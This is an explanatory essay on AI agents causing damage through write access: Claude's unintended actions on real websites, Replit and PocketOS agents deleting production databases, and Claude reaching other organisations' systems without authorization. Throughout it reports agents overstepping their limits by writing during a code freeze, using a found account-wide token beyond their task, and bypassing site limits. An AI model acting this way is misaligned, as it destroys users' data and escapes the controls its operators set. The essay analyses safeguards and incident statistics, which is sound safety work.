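Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. It notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, but didn't name the organisations, partly at their request.

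As a remedy, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This is stricter than a read-only limit, but it avoids having to predict how each site will respond to a request. A read-only limit would be hard to enforce on the open web because some sites let an ordinary GET request delete content, as Backpack did in 2005.

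Simulated websites may not reveal how a model behaves on real ones. The suspension also covers only evaluations, but some of the unintended actions happened during Anthropic's ordinary internal use. Staff who need an agent to work on the live web still depend on narrower limits, such as a list of permitted sites or approval before the agent submits a form.

### Where read-only access would have been enough

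The table starts with the cases where a read-only credential would have prevented the damage without blocking the step the agent was supposed to take.

| Case | Did the task require writing to the live system? | Access that allowed the harm | Recovery | What would have prevented the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Replit, July 2025** | no, because of the freeze | write access to the live database | data recovered | read-only credential for live data |
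| **Developer's website, July 2026** | not for the comparison, but for later repairs | direct write access to the live database | much of the data, after a rebuild | read-only credential and a disposable test database |
| **PocketOS, April 2026** | no, but the token's intended job did | account-wide token in a file the agent could read | all data, after more than 30 hours | token limited to domains, or kept out of the agent's reach |
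| **Gym, August 2026** | yes | power to cancel any customer's place | the agent couldn't restore the place | server check on who owns a reservation |
| **Anthropic, October 2026** | depends on the evaluation | live web access | minimal impact, agencies notified | no live connection during evaluations |

In both cases at the top, the agent also needed somewhere else to write. Developers are likely to give an agent write access to the live database if it is the only one they have, so a read-only limit is easier to keep when a test copy already exists.

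The PocketOS incident is harder to classify because the staging task didn't need even read-only access to production, and a read-only credential wouldn't have stopped the agent from using the powerful token it found. A station that gives its maintenance agent a read-only database role should therefore also search the agent's computer for other credentials.

Backups made a large difference to how these cases ended, but they can restore only the data they contain. Railway could restore three months of bookings, but rental companies had already spent a Saturday without them.

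### What a collection of incidents can't show

These five cases show that agents with write access sometimes do serious damage, but not how often, because a list of incidents leaves out the agents that caused none. Suppose a collection lists 200 harmful incidents in a year, each caused by a different agent. Those agents would be 2 percent of all agents with write access if there were 10,000 that year, but only 0.002 percent if there were 10 million.

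A collection of public incidents leaves out many losses. Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs to large audiences, but a company that restores a table from a backup may never tell anyone. Successful safeguards are even less visible, because when a read-only role blocks a deletion, the result is an error message, which is rarely news. The collection therefore contains mostly systems with weak limits, and nobody can use it to calculate how much better the well-protected systems did.

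Individual entries can also be unreliable. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, reports "significant data loss". The entry is dated 27 April, the day after Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page is more cautiously worded and states that the Replit agent "reportedly" deleted the database. A total of such entries partly measures news coverage and may include losses that were later reversed.

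A company that keeps complete records can search them for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. A first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

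The incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because Claude had little or no opportunity to reach an outside system in most of the added transcripts. Neither rate applies to a pumping station, because in all four incidents a misconfigured security test connected Claude to the internet after it had been told there was no connection, and the models ran without the safeguards of the released versions.

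The count also depends on how severe a case must be to qualify. The unintended actions that Anthropic reported in October aren't among the four, because Anthropic considers them much less severe.

Incident lists also don't compare agents with people, who sometimes delete live databases too. A manager deciding whether to give an agent write access would need to know how often an employee with the same rights, doing the same work, causes similar damage. Agents may do better on some tasks and worse on others, and they may repeat a mistake faster.

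The station can measure part of this itself, because its audit log records the harmless sessions as well. But rare accidents take a long time to rule out. If the agent completes 3,000 independent sessions without a harmful write, the station can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000, since

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

At ten sessions a day, that takes about ten months, and a new model or an added tool would start the count again.
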